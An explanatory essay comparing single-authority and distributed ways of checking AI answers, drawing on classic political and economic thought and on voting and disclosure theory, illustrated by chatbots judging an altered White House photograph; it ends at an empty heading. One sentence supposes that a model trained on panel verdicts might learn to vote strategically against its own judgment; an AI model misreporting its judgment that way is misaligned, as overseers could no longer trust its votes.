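# Single authority or distributed verification: how to establish truth and make decisions with AI

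## Two ways of settling a question with AI

People now ask large language models (AI systems trained on text) many of the factual questions they used to take to search engines, newspapers and experts. There are two ways to settle such questions. Under single authority, one person, body or AI system gives the answer, and nobody else's check can overturn it. Under distributed verification, several agents check or contest an answer, and a rule turns their checks into a verdict. Long before AI, philosophers, economists and statesmen argued over this choice for governments, markets and science, and many of the present arguments about AI draw on theirs.

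*Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes how four chatbots judged an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, repeatedly called the picture authentic. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rejected it, and Microsoft's Copilot said the evidence was insufficient.

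A user who asks only Grok treats it as a single authority and comes away with a false belief. A user who asks all four systems gets one vote that the photograph is real, two that it is fake and one abstention, and needs a rule for combining them. The photograph is judged fake by two votes to one if the rule ignores abstentions, but there is no verdict if the rule requires more than half of all four votes.

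The poll of four chatbots did better than Grok, but a user who happened to ask only Gemini would also have done better, with a quarter of the effort. Adding chatbots does not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several returned misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. When the models in a poll make the same mistake, their agreement makes the user more confident in it.

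### Producing, checking and deciding

Settling a question involves up to three jobs: producing an answer, checking it, and deciding whether it stands. A person or a rule can make the decision. The poll of four chatbots involves almost no checking, because each model produces its answer without access to the others' and the count decides the result. A fact-checker who tracks down the unaltered original is checking. A lone chatbot that drafts an answer, searches the web and revises its draft does all three jobs itself. Its check may be real, but no outsider's check can change the result.

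The main distributed methods divide these jobs differently. In a vote, several people or models answer the same question separately and the most common answer wins. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives conditions under which the majority is more likely to be right than a single judge. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a person or a model, then decides. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a statement turns out to be true, and the price serves as the group's estimate of how likely that is. Bridging is a scoring rule that favours content rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The social network X uses it to choose which Community Notes, short pieces of context written by users, appear under posts. In a formal proof check, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a language so exact that a small program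 can verify every step, and anyone can rerun the program. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer examine its system or its claims and report what they find.

In debate, one judge decides, but the method still counts as distributed because the judge must hear from someone whose task is to find faults in the answer.

### The case for many checkers

*On Liberty* (Mill, 1859) argues that governments and publics should not silence opinions, because they are fallible. Anyone who forbids others to contest a claim treats his own certainty as absolute certainty. Mill considered the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be wrong, so they may suppress harmful doctrines on the same basis. He answered that presuming a belief true after everyone has had the chance to refute it is different from assuming it true in order to stop them from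 trying. People have reason to act on an answer only because others are free to contest it. Our best-supported beliefs, he wrote, have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

People who cite Mill in support of distributed AI tend to leave out how little he trusted majority opinion. He thought that on any matter that is not self-evident, ninety-nine people are incapable of judging it for every one who is capable. His view doesn't support a panel of models that outvotes a lone dissenter and discards the dissenter's reasons. He also conceded that open argument often hardens the views of those who take part. He thought it benefits the "calmer and more disinterested bystander", whose position is similar to that of the judge in an AI debate.

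In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked whether one central authority or many separate people should plan an economy. He answered that it depends on which arrangement makes fuller use of what people already know. No single mind holds all of this knowledge, and much of it concerns particular circumstances. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opening that will be gone next week. A central board cannot get such knowledge from statistics, because statistics lump together items whose differences matter. Prices convey it instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on tin without knowing whether a source of supply has failed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

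Hayek conceded that, for scientific knowledge, a body of suitably chosen experts might command the best of what is known, although somebody must choose the experts. A model trained on a large share of the world's published text resembles such a body, so his concession probably covers more now than it did in 1945. It doesn't cover what nobody has written down. Whoever took the dinner photograph knows what was in the frame, but a chatbot can only infer it until that person publishes the original. Hayek was also writing about the use of resources, and applying his ideas to the truth of statements requires a further argument. Prediction markets are an attempt to extend his ideas in this way.

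Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, came closest to the problem of finding truth. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) imagined a group that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, hardly any of the pieces fit together. If each helper gets a full duplicate set, the group does little better than its best member. The group works much faster than any individual could when everyone works on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each helper can see what the others' moves have made possible. If one person directs every move, the group does no better than that person would alone.

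Polanyi argues that science works like the helpers who can see each other. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge the fields next to his own, and these overlaps form chains that carry common standards from astronomy to medicine. He describes authority in science as "established between scientists, not above them". His historical evidence is weaker than his puzzle. It comes largely from British episodes in the 1940s, including an attempt by Royal Society committees to list neglected subjects for the universities. The lists had little effect, and Polanyi, who had thought the exercise pointless before it began, took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do unprompted.

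Supporters of distributed verification disagree about whether participants should see each other's work. Votes carry the most information when the voters have not copied each other, but the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw example succeed because they watch each other. Separate answers probably suit a question with a short answer, such as whether a photograph is real, while shared work suits a long problem that people solve piece by piece. Anyone who builds a team of AI models has to choose when its members may look at each other's work, and the classic texts do not settle this question.

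### The case for one authority

The best-known argument for a single decision-maker comes from the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. In *The Federalist 70*, Alexander Hamilton (1788) argued for a single president rather than several equal magistrates or a president who needed a council's consent.

Hamilton wrote that one person decides faster and keeps secrets better than several, and that each person added reduces these advantages. Divided command also undermines coordination. Officeholders of equal rank can split the public into factions, and people whose advice was rejected feel bound in honour to see the plan fail. In a legislature, the opposition has to stop once a law has passed, but in a divided executive it continues, weakening a measure from its first step to its last.

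Hamilton gave special weight to responsibility. When several people share a decision, each can say "I was overruled by my council", and the public cannot tell whether it is true. In New York, the governor and a council filled offices together, and when appointments were scandalous, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed his nominations. AI companies could shift blame in the same way. If Grok alone calls a fake photograph real, the company that runs it is responsible, but if four companies' models vote and get it wrong, each company can blame the other three. Hamilton added that a small committee is worse than either one person or a large group, since its members can easily combine and then protect each other. He had councils of six to a dozen people in mind, which is larger than many panels of models.

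Hamilton's argument has limits that matter for AI. He was writing about carrying out decisions, and he left deliberation to a large legislature, where he thought a quick decision was more often harmful than helpful. He and Mill disagree less than they appear to, because one person can decide, as Hamilton wanted, while everyone remains free to check, as Mill wanted. Hamilton's executive also has to depend on the people, who can watch and remove him. People who rely on an AI system's answers usually have no vote on who owns it, though the owner, a company or person, can change how it answers.

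A more recent argument for authority is that falsehoods can do damage while they are still being contested. Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do* applies Mill to AI and sides with him, but it grants that an oracle-like system offers stability, clarity and speed. It also grants that bogus medical advice can do irreversible harm before anyone rebuts it. The essay argues that AI can also carry rebuttals further and faster than people could, but acknowledges that platforms built to maximise engagement can shield false claims from effective rebuttal, and that false beliefs sometimes last for centuries. Whether Mill's confidence in open contest is justified therefore depends on how quickly corrections arrive and who sees them, which researchers can measure.

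### Why the choice is rarely pure

In every distributed system, somebody writes the rules. In the poll on the photograph, whoever picked the four chatbots and decided how to treat Copilot's abstention had considerable influence on the verdict. X sets the formula behind Community Notes. Polanyi's republic of science has referees who reject papers that scientists currently find implausible. He admitted that referees sometimes suppress original work, but he accepted that risk in order to keep out cranks.

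A single authority may consult as many people as it likes. Hamilton read New Jersey's constitution as giving the governor a council whose resolutions did not bind him. A chatbot that reads twenty web pages before it answers is likewise not bound by them. Automated content moderation, as Cosmos Institute describes it, falls between a single authority and distributed verification. A user can appeal to a human moderator, who checks the post against a written policy, but the user cannot contest the policy. Systems are therefore better classified by whether an outsider's check can change the verdict, and by who can change the rule, than by how many participants they have.

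### Three tests

The simplest test of an arrangement is accuracy, measured by comparing its answers with ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the system. A fair test also counts the questions it answers late or not at all. Community Notes, for example, can arrive late, miss posts altogether or never appear because the raters disagree. A procedure that is always right when it gives a verdict, but seldom gives one, may leave people worse informed than a faster, less accurate one.

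An arrangement also has to keep working as AI improves, and one that is accurate today can still fail later. Nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research warn that critical review of AI by human peers could become obsolete as AI systems take over the work of producing and evaluating knowledge. They want AI systems to demonstrate their competence and make claims that others can test, and they want sound institutions around those systems. Their paper reasons about where the technology is heading and does not measure how far human checking has already declined. The dinner photograph is easy to check, because a person who finds the original can see what somebody changed. A long proof that only a handful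 of specialists can follow is much harder to check, and some future proofs may be too difficult for any specialist.

The remaining test is whose interests the result serves. A system for finding the truth is captured when it serves those who run it or take part in it. Under a single authority, the owner is the obvious person to capture it. Under distributed verification, others might too, since voters, traders and note-writers may all have a stake in the verdict. Average accuracy can hide capture completely, because a system may be right on almost every question and wrong on the few that its owner cares about.

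### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mill, Hayek, Polanyi and Hamilton offer reasons and examples, but these don't show how well any arrangement of AI systems performs. A theorem guarantees its conclusion if its assumptions hold, and the proof shows which assumption is crucial. No theorem can establish whether real models satisfy that assumption, for instance whether their errors are independent.

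In a controlled experiment, a researcher puts the same questions to both arrangements, keeps everything else equal, and can then attribute the difference in accuracy to the arrangement. This requires questions with known answers, but people worry most about questions that no human can answer. Experimenters imitate these by hiding information from the judge, though results from a judge who has not read a document may not apply to one who could not understand it. Results also become outdated quickly as newer models replace the ones tested.

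Studies of systems in use include real stakes and real attempts to cheat, but they don't allow a clean comparison. People choose which posts to ask a chatbot about, and volunteers choose which posts to write notes on, so the two sets of posts may differ to begin with. Often there is also no ground truth, so researchers can only measure whether the systems agree with each other.

Case reports show that something can happen, and sometimes how. The photograph is one such case, and it shows that four well-known chatbots can give three different responses to the same picture. It doesn't show how often Grok or ChatGPT is wrong, because a journalist would report that a chatbot defended a fake but not that all four got it right.

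## When many judges beat one, according to the theory of voting

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), every judge must have the same probability of being right, and that probability must be above one half. The judges' errors must also be independent, meaning that learning one judge is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, as an odd number of judges grows, the probability that the majority is right increases and approaches certainty.

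If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The chance that five particular judges are right and the other four wrong is 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, and there are 126 ways to choose the five, so exactly five are right 17.2% of the time. Adding the chances that exactly six, seven, eight or nine are right (26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%) gives the 90% total. A majority of three such judges is right 78% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five is right 98% of the time. Majorities do better than single judges because the judges err on different questions, so the others usually outvote whoever is wrong.

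By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than not. If each of nine judges is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time. This matters even for good judges, because a judge who is right 70% of the time on average can still do worse than chance on trick questions, such as those involving a skilfully altered photograph.

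According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges' errors become independent only if we sort questions finely enough to hold constant everything the judges have in common, such as the evidence they all saw. But sorting questions this finely almost always produces some sets in which the shared evidence misleads everyone. A later version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, allows for misleading questions as long as they are no more common than questions on which the evidence is equally helpful. Under this version, larger groups of judges are still more reliable, but even a huge group is right only about as often as the evidence points the right way.

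Repeated answers from a single model have a similar limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, derive that a vote among many samples from one model settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Voting removes the luck of a single sample, but when the model's most common answer is wrong, adding samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

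### Judges who share their mistakes

Judges' errors may not be independent even when the judges work separately. The four chatbots that judged the White House dinner photograph answered separately, but they all looked at the same altered picture. Models may also have learned from the same text, in which case if one model is wrong, others probably are too.

A simple model shows how much shared judgment reduces a majority's accuracy. Suppose that with probability c all nine judges share one judgment, which is right 70% of the time, and that otherwise they judge separately and their majority is right 90% of the time. Overall, the majority is right with probability 0.7c + 0.90(1 − c). At c = 0.44 that is about 81%, down from 90%. Adding judges helps only in the 56% of cases where they judge separately, so it cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.56, or about 87%.

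In this model c is also the correlation between any two judges, r, which is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. Statisticians often summarise a correlated panel of N judges by its effective number of votes, N / (1 + (N − 1)r). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 have about 2 effective votes, and adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1/r, or about 2.3. In *Odds Law*, a single-author preprint, Aksu (2026) derives the formula by finding how many independent judges would have a vote share that varies as much as the panel's.

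The formula describes the spread of the vote count and does not by itself give the majority's accuracy. Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, and who settle ties with a coin toss, are together right 70% of the time. The nine correlated judges also have about two effective votes, but their majority is right 81% of the time, more often than the majority of three independent judges.

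A panel's accuracy also depends on why its members agree. In each panel below, a judge is right 70% of the time and the correlation between two ordinary members is about 0.09.

| Why the judges' errors coincide | Accuracy that the majority approaches as the panel grows |
|---|---|
| All judges share one judgment 9% of the time | 97% |
| Half the questions are easy (each judge is right 84% of the time) and half are hard (56%) | 100% |
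| Each judge copies one opinion leader 30% of the time and otherwise judges alone | 70% |

When some questions are easy and others hard, the judges tend to err together on the hard ones, but each is still right more than half the time, so a large enough panel reaches the right answer. The opinion leader does far more damage. Followers judge alone 70% of the time and are right in 70% of those cases, so when the leader is wrong, each votes correctly only 49% of the time. A very large panel therefore repeats every mistake its leader makes. If followers copied the leader only 25% of the time, that figure would rise to 52.5%, and a large enough panel would overrule the leader. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) translates the influence of opinion leaders into standard correlation measures, which makes results from the two kinds of model easier to combine. Aksu proves the general rule that a very large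 panel errs as often as shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below one half.

Correlation between advisers can even make the majority slightly more accurate. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) construct a panel of three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two on 30%, and none on the other 20%. The correlation between advisers is about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for three independent advisers of the same accuracy. The panel does better because two wrong advisers never outvote one who is right.

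Judges can't be counted on to make independent errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three AI classifiers that label speakers at city council meetings, all running on the same underlying model. Individually they were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

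### When agreement is a warning

Suppose that true and false claims are equally common and that nine judges, each right 70% of the time, all give the same verdict. If their errors are independent, the verdict is right 99.95% of the time. If they instead share one judgment with probability 0.44 and otherwise judge independently, the verdict is right only about 71% of the time, because nearly all unanimous verdicts come from shared judgments. A vote of eight to one is then right more than 99% of the time, since a single dissent shows that the judges worked separately. A vote of six to three is right 93% of the time, so it is also better evidence than a unanimous vote.

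Real panels rarely switch so cleanly between sharing a source and judging separately, but the same reasoning applies. If judges normally disagree now and then, perfect agreement suggests they may all be relying on the same faulty source.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows that the effect can also arise when reviewers' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In the paper's example, each of nine reviewers approves 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones. Approval by eight reviewers can be better evidence of quality than approval by all nine, because a bad proposal whose flaw none of them can detect tends to win every vote, while a good proposal usually loses one or two. The best rule may even reject proposals with too much support. A single correlation averaged over good and bad cases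 would hide this difference, so anyone designing a panel needs to measure the two correlations separately. Li and Hai found that they can differ among real language models.

Users can misread disagreement as well. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet at least two advisers disagree with the majority on about 61% of questions. A user who took every split as a sign of failure would distrust a panel whose majority is almost always right. Close votes are still less reliable. With fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote is eight to six.

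Correlated errors tend to produce fewer splits and more unanimous mistakes. If the same fourteen advisers erred independently, all of them would be wrong on about one question in twenty million. In a simulation by Sasahara and colleagues with strongly correlated advisers, all of them were wrong on about one in 66. Sasahara and colleagues propose treating it as a sign of shared errors when a panel splits less often than independent advisers would. But panels also split less often on easy questions, so the comparison has to allow for difficulty. They have not yet tried it on real panels.

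### One approval or two

Majority voting does not distinguish between accepting something bad and rejecting something good. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared how organisations trade these two errors against each other. In what they called a hierarchy, a proposal passes only if every screener approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. Suppose two independent screeners each pass 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones.

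| Rule | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Errors per 100 good and 100 bad proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener decides | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | 45 |
| Either may approve | 96% | 51% | 55 |

Requiring both approvals makes the fewest errors here, but the better rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If losing a good proposal does twice as much harm as passing a bad one, requiring only one approval does the least harm. A company deciding whether to release code might want two approvals, while a newsroom looking for leads might want one. Both rules work less well when the screeners' judgments are correlated. If the two screeners share one judgment 44% of the time, requiring both approvals lets through 18% of bad proposals instead of 9%, and requiring only one passes 89% of good proposals instead of 96%.

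Li and Hai tested whether panel designers can use this theory. They collected votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review, and scored each voting rule by a weighted sum of its two error rates, so lower scores were better. Simple majority scored 60.25. Choosing the number of approvals required based on how serious each error was, and assuming the models were independent, lowered the score to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations lowered it only slightly more, to 50.77. At least on tasks like these, a designer who knows the models' error rates can get most of the benefit without working out how their mistakes overlap.

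Requiring approvals can also take far fewer calls to a model than collecting votes. Each independent approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the checker's approval rate for right answers divided by its approval rate for wrong ones. In Aksu's example, a solver is right 55% of the time and a checker approves 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so each approval multiplies the odds by four. An answer that passes five independent checks is then right more than 99.9% of the time. Aksu estimates that reaching the same accuracy by voting would take about 1,400 votes from such solvers, while checking would take a few dozen calls, including those needed to replace rejected answers. However, independent checks are as hard to obtain as independent votes. If five checkers read the same misleading evidence, the last four may add little to the first.

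### Voting against one's own judgment

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges vote for what they believe. In 1996 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that voting this way can be irrational even when every judge wants the panel to be right. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly split, so a rational judge should consider what an even split would imply about the right answer.

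Suppose that true and false claims are equally common, and that three judges decide by majority. A true claim looks true to each judge 90% of the time, and a false claim looks true 40% of the time. If a claim looks true to one judge, that impression alone makes it 69% likely to be true. But the judge's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, which means that the claim looked false to one of them. Since true claims rarely look false to anyone, this is strong evidence that the claim is false. Given all three impressions, the claim is only 46% likely to be true, so the judge should vote against it.

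Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied this reasoning in 1998 to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes guilty. If the others are voting on their evidence, their agreement makes guilt almost certain, so a juror with doubts should vote guilty anyway. When every juror reasons this way, the votes reveal little about the jurors' evidence.

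Requiring a unanimous vote to convict can put innocent defendants at greater risk, even though people adopt the rule to protect them. Suppose each of twelve jurors has evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, thinks convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty are equally bad, and initially considers guilt and innocence equally likely. In the equilibrium of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors whose evidence points to innocence still vote guilty about 82% of the time under the unanimity rule. The jury convicts about 21% of innocent defendants, and a larger jury does no better. If seven votes were enough to convict, it would be rational for jurors to vote as their evidence points, and the jury would convict only about 4% of innocent defendants.

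These results depend on judges who know the voting rule and work out when their votes would decide the outcome. Jurors with the same aims can largely avoid the problem by sharing their evidence before they vote. An AI model that receives only the question has no voting rule to reason about, but a model trained on the panel's verdicts might learn to vote strategically. Voters have another reason to hide what they think if a platform pays them to match the majority.

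### Majorities that contradict themselves

People often want a panel's reasons as well as its verdict, and a majority vote can produce reasons that contradict the verdict. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose a photograph is a genuine record of a dinner only if somebody took it at the dinner and nobody altered it afterwards.

| | Taken at the dinner? | Unaltered? | Genuine record? |
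|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each judge is consistent, majorities can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule, majority or otherwise, can guarantee a consistent result for every combination of consistent opinions if it treats all judges alike and all the linked propositions alike.

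A panel can avoid this problem by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion and giving no collective reasons for it. If three independent judges are each right about each premise 70% of the time, the panel recognises a genuine photograph 61% of the time when it votes on the premises and about 49% of the time when it votes on the conclusion. If the photograph is from the dinner but has been altered, the panel wrongly accepts it 17% of the time when it votes on the premises and 11% of the time when it votes on the conclusion. Whoever chooses what the panel votes on can therefore sometimes decide the verdict without changing any judge's mind.

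### When the best judge beats the panel

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all judges are equally accurate, so it compares a panel with a typical member. When their accuracy differs, adding judges can make a panel worse. If two judges who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Two equally accurate weaker judges would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for the panel to beat its best member.

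Unequal votes solve this problem in theory. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed that when judges are independent and their accuracy is known, the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the judge's odds of being right. The judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.4. Six of the weaker judges would have to agree to overrule the strong one. If the panel has only two weaker judges, the strong judge wins every disagreement, so the best rule is in effect to let that judge decide alone.

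Setting the weights requires a track record on questions with known answers. Without one, nobody knows which of the three judges to trust, and picking one at random gives the right answer 70% of the time. The panel does better, at 79%, though the best judge reaches 90%. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined different open-weight models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the mixed teams clearly beat their average member but not their strongest. On rough numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, a team of five small models did better than any of its members.

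## Game theory of contests between interested parties

Unlike Condorcet's judges, who all want the right answer, lawyers, sellers and lobbyists want a particular answer, but they often know more than the person who has to decide. Economists have studied when that person, the judge, can still learn the truth from them. They look for equilibria in their models, meaning outcomes in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The results depend heavily on whether the parties can forge evidence or only hide it, and on whether somebody gains from revealing each fact.

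### One party with something to hide

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the seller holds a certificate that states it. He can show the certificate or withhold it, but he can't forge one. The buyer pays whatever she expects the product to be worth.

If no seller showed a certificate, the buyer would pay the average, 5.5, so sellers with quality 6 or more would gain by showing theirs. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has quality 5 at most, and she offers 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 then show their certificates, which lowers the offer to 2, so the seller with quality 3 does the same. The offer drops to 1.5, and the seller with quality 2 shows a certificate too. Only the seller with quality 1 stays silent, and the buyer can infer that quality from the silence. Economists call this unravelling. The buyer learns the seller's quality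 from one self-interested party, without an opponent to contest the seller's claims.

Unravelling fails if the buyer doesn't consider why a seller is silent. She keeps paying silent sellers 5.5, so those with quality 5 or less never show their certificates, and she overpays them by 2.5 on average.

A sceptical buyer also learns less if some sellers have no certificate to show, a case Ronald Dye modelled in 1985. If half of all sellers have none, whatever their quality, sellers with certificates of 1 to 4 can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers without one. The buyer offers about 4.6 to any silent seller, so only sellers with certificates of 5 or more show them.

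### Adding an opponent

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties reveals all the relevant information. A judge who knows what evidence could exist and what the parties want may not need competition, because she can reason as the sceptical buyer does. A naive judge needs help, which an opponent can provide. Suppose a rival who wants the price to be low has a copy of the seller's certificate. The naive buyer still pays 5.5 when she sees nothing, so the seller shows the certificate if it says 6 or more, and the rival shows it otherwise. The buyer learns the quality every time without having to interpret silence.

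This works because, at every level of quality, one of the two parties gains by revealing it to her. Extra parties don't help a naive buyer if they all want the same thing. Two sales assistants on commission would both hide a certificate showing low quality, and two drug makers whose products share a side effect might both keep quiet about it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition is not generally enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Competition can make up for her lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

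An opponent can also make silence harder to interpret. Suppose the seller and the rival each have a copy of the certificate only half the time, independently of each other. When neither shows it, the buyer can't tell whether the seller is hiding a low certificate or the rival is hiding a high one, so she offers 5.5. A seller with quality 5 would have shown his certificate if there were no rival, but now he hides it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that when two opposed parties may hold the same evidence and showing it is free, each discloses less than it would alone. The buyer is still better off here than with the seller alone, because the rival reveals low certificates that the seller would have hidden.

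### Two advocates or one investigator

An arbitrator can decide a dispute using evidence presented by the opposing parties (an adversarial procedure) or by investigating it directly (an inquisitorial procedure). In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1996) found the adversarial procedure strictly better in his model, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. He attributed the advantage to increasing returns, because each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

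A simplified case shows how a contest between interested parties can lead to more accurate decisions than an investigation by a neutral arbitrator. A plaintiff and a defendant are equally likely to be in the right. When the plaintiff is right, she can prove it 90% of the time, and when the defendant is right, he can prove it 50% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds proof 70% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise tosses a coin, so he errs in 15% of cases. If he hears the parties instead and neither proves anything, he should rule against the plaintiff, because she would probably have had proof if she were right. He then errs only when she is right but lacks proof, which happens in 5% of cases.

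The arbitrator has to know which party is better informed for the contest to improve on his own investigation. If he tosses a coin whenever both parties are silent, he decides correctly 85% of the time, no better than by investigating himself. If he mistakenly expects the defendant to have the proof, and rules against the defendant when nobody produces any, he decides correctly only 75% of the time. In this simple version, the contest also loses its advantage if both parties can prove their case equally often.

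Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither regime always does better. In their model of the adversarial regime, each party produces the evidence most favourable to itself and the court works from the difference between these extremes. In the inquisitorial regime, an idealised inquisitor averages a neutral sample. The parties have better information, but the inquisitor is impartial.

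*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave a reason to hire two partisans to find evidence instead of one neutral investigator. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. She changes policy if there is evidence for only one side, and otherwise keeps the status quo. She can't write a contract that pays for effort or evidence, so pay has to depend on the decision. Suppose that investigating one side costs 1 and finds evidence half the time.

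| Evidence found | Decision | Lone investigator's pay | Pay of A's advocate | Pay of B's advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A only | A | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| For B only | B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| For both | Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An advocate wins if he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't. This happens a quarter of the time, so a prize of 4 just covers the cost of searching. The lone investigator stops once he has evidence for A, because evidence for B would cancel it and he would lose his pay. With these odds, no other payments tied to the decision would make him investigate both sides.

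Advocates become more expensive when evidence can turn up at different times. Once A's advocate has found something, B's advocate can at best restore the status quo, so he stops looking unless he is paid for that too. But if he is, an advocate can sometimes be paid without doing any work. Beniers and colleagues show that the decision-maker can avoid overpaying by letting one advocate finish before she sets the other's pay, but this makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

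### When more competition doesn't help

A certificate is hard evidence, but an expert often offers only an opinion that the judge can't check. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a judge who consults two such experts, both biased, one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, the judge may learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other. Kartik and colleagues find that when the parties instead have independent hard evidence and can show it for free, another party always helps the judge, even if it has the same bias as the first.

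Rivals can still leave the judge ignorant if each can reveal facts only about itself. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let consumers learn how well its own drug would work for them. The table shows the share of consumers who buy from company 1, then the share who buy from company 2.

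| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

In one example, two rival drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would reveal everything, because that raises their combined sales from 50% of consumers to 68%. Competition would inform consumers if each company could also test the other's drug, since each would willingly expose its rival. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that collusion can reveal more than competition, for some preferences the parties might have, unless each party can bring about any more informative outcome by itself, given what the others reveal.

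They find a similar problem in a race to publish news. An outlet that takes time to check a story informs the public better, but in their example it tends to lose readers to a faster rival. If neither outlet cares much about informing the public, both rush. An embargo that makes them publish at the same time removes the reward for speed.

Disclosure can also be costly, because it takes lawyers' time or gives away trade secrets. Kartik and colleagues find that each party then reveals less when the others reveal more. A party with fairly good evidence shows it despite the cost because the judge would otherwise assume something worse. If another party will also present evidence, that evidence will on average move the judge towards the truth, so staying silent does the first party less harm and it may decide that disclosure isn't worth the cost.

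The judge can end up worse off as a result, even when the second party opposes the first. In one of their examples, a party's evidence comes in four strengths. A party on its own shows the two most favourable, and the judge's average squared error is 0.1864. When an opponent joins, each side shows only its most favourable, and the error rises to 0.19. This increase is small, given that the error would be 0.25 if the judge heard nothing.

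The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than showing it. Each party then discloses more when the others do, and the judge always gains from hearing another party. Fines are one cost of hiding evidence. In 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

### Forged evidence and wasted effort

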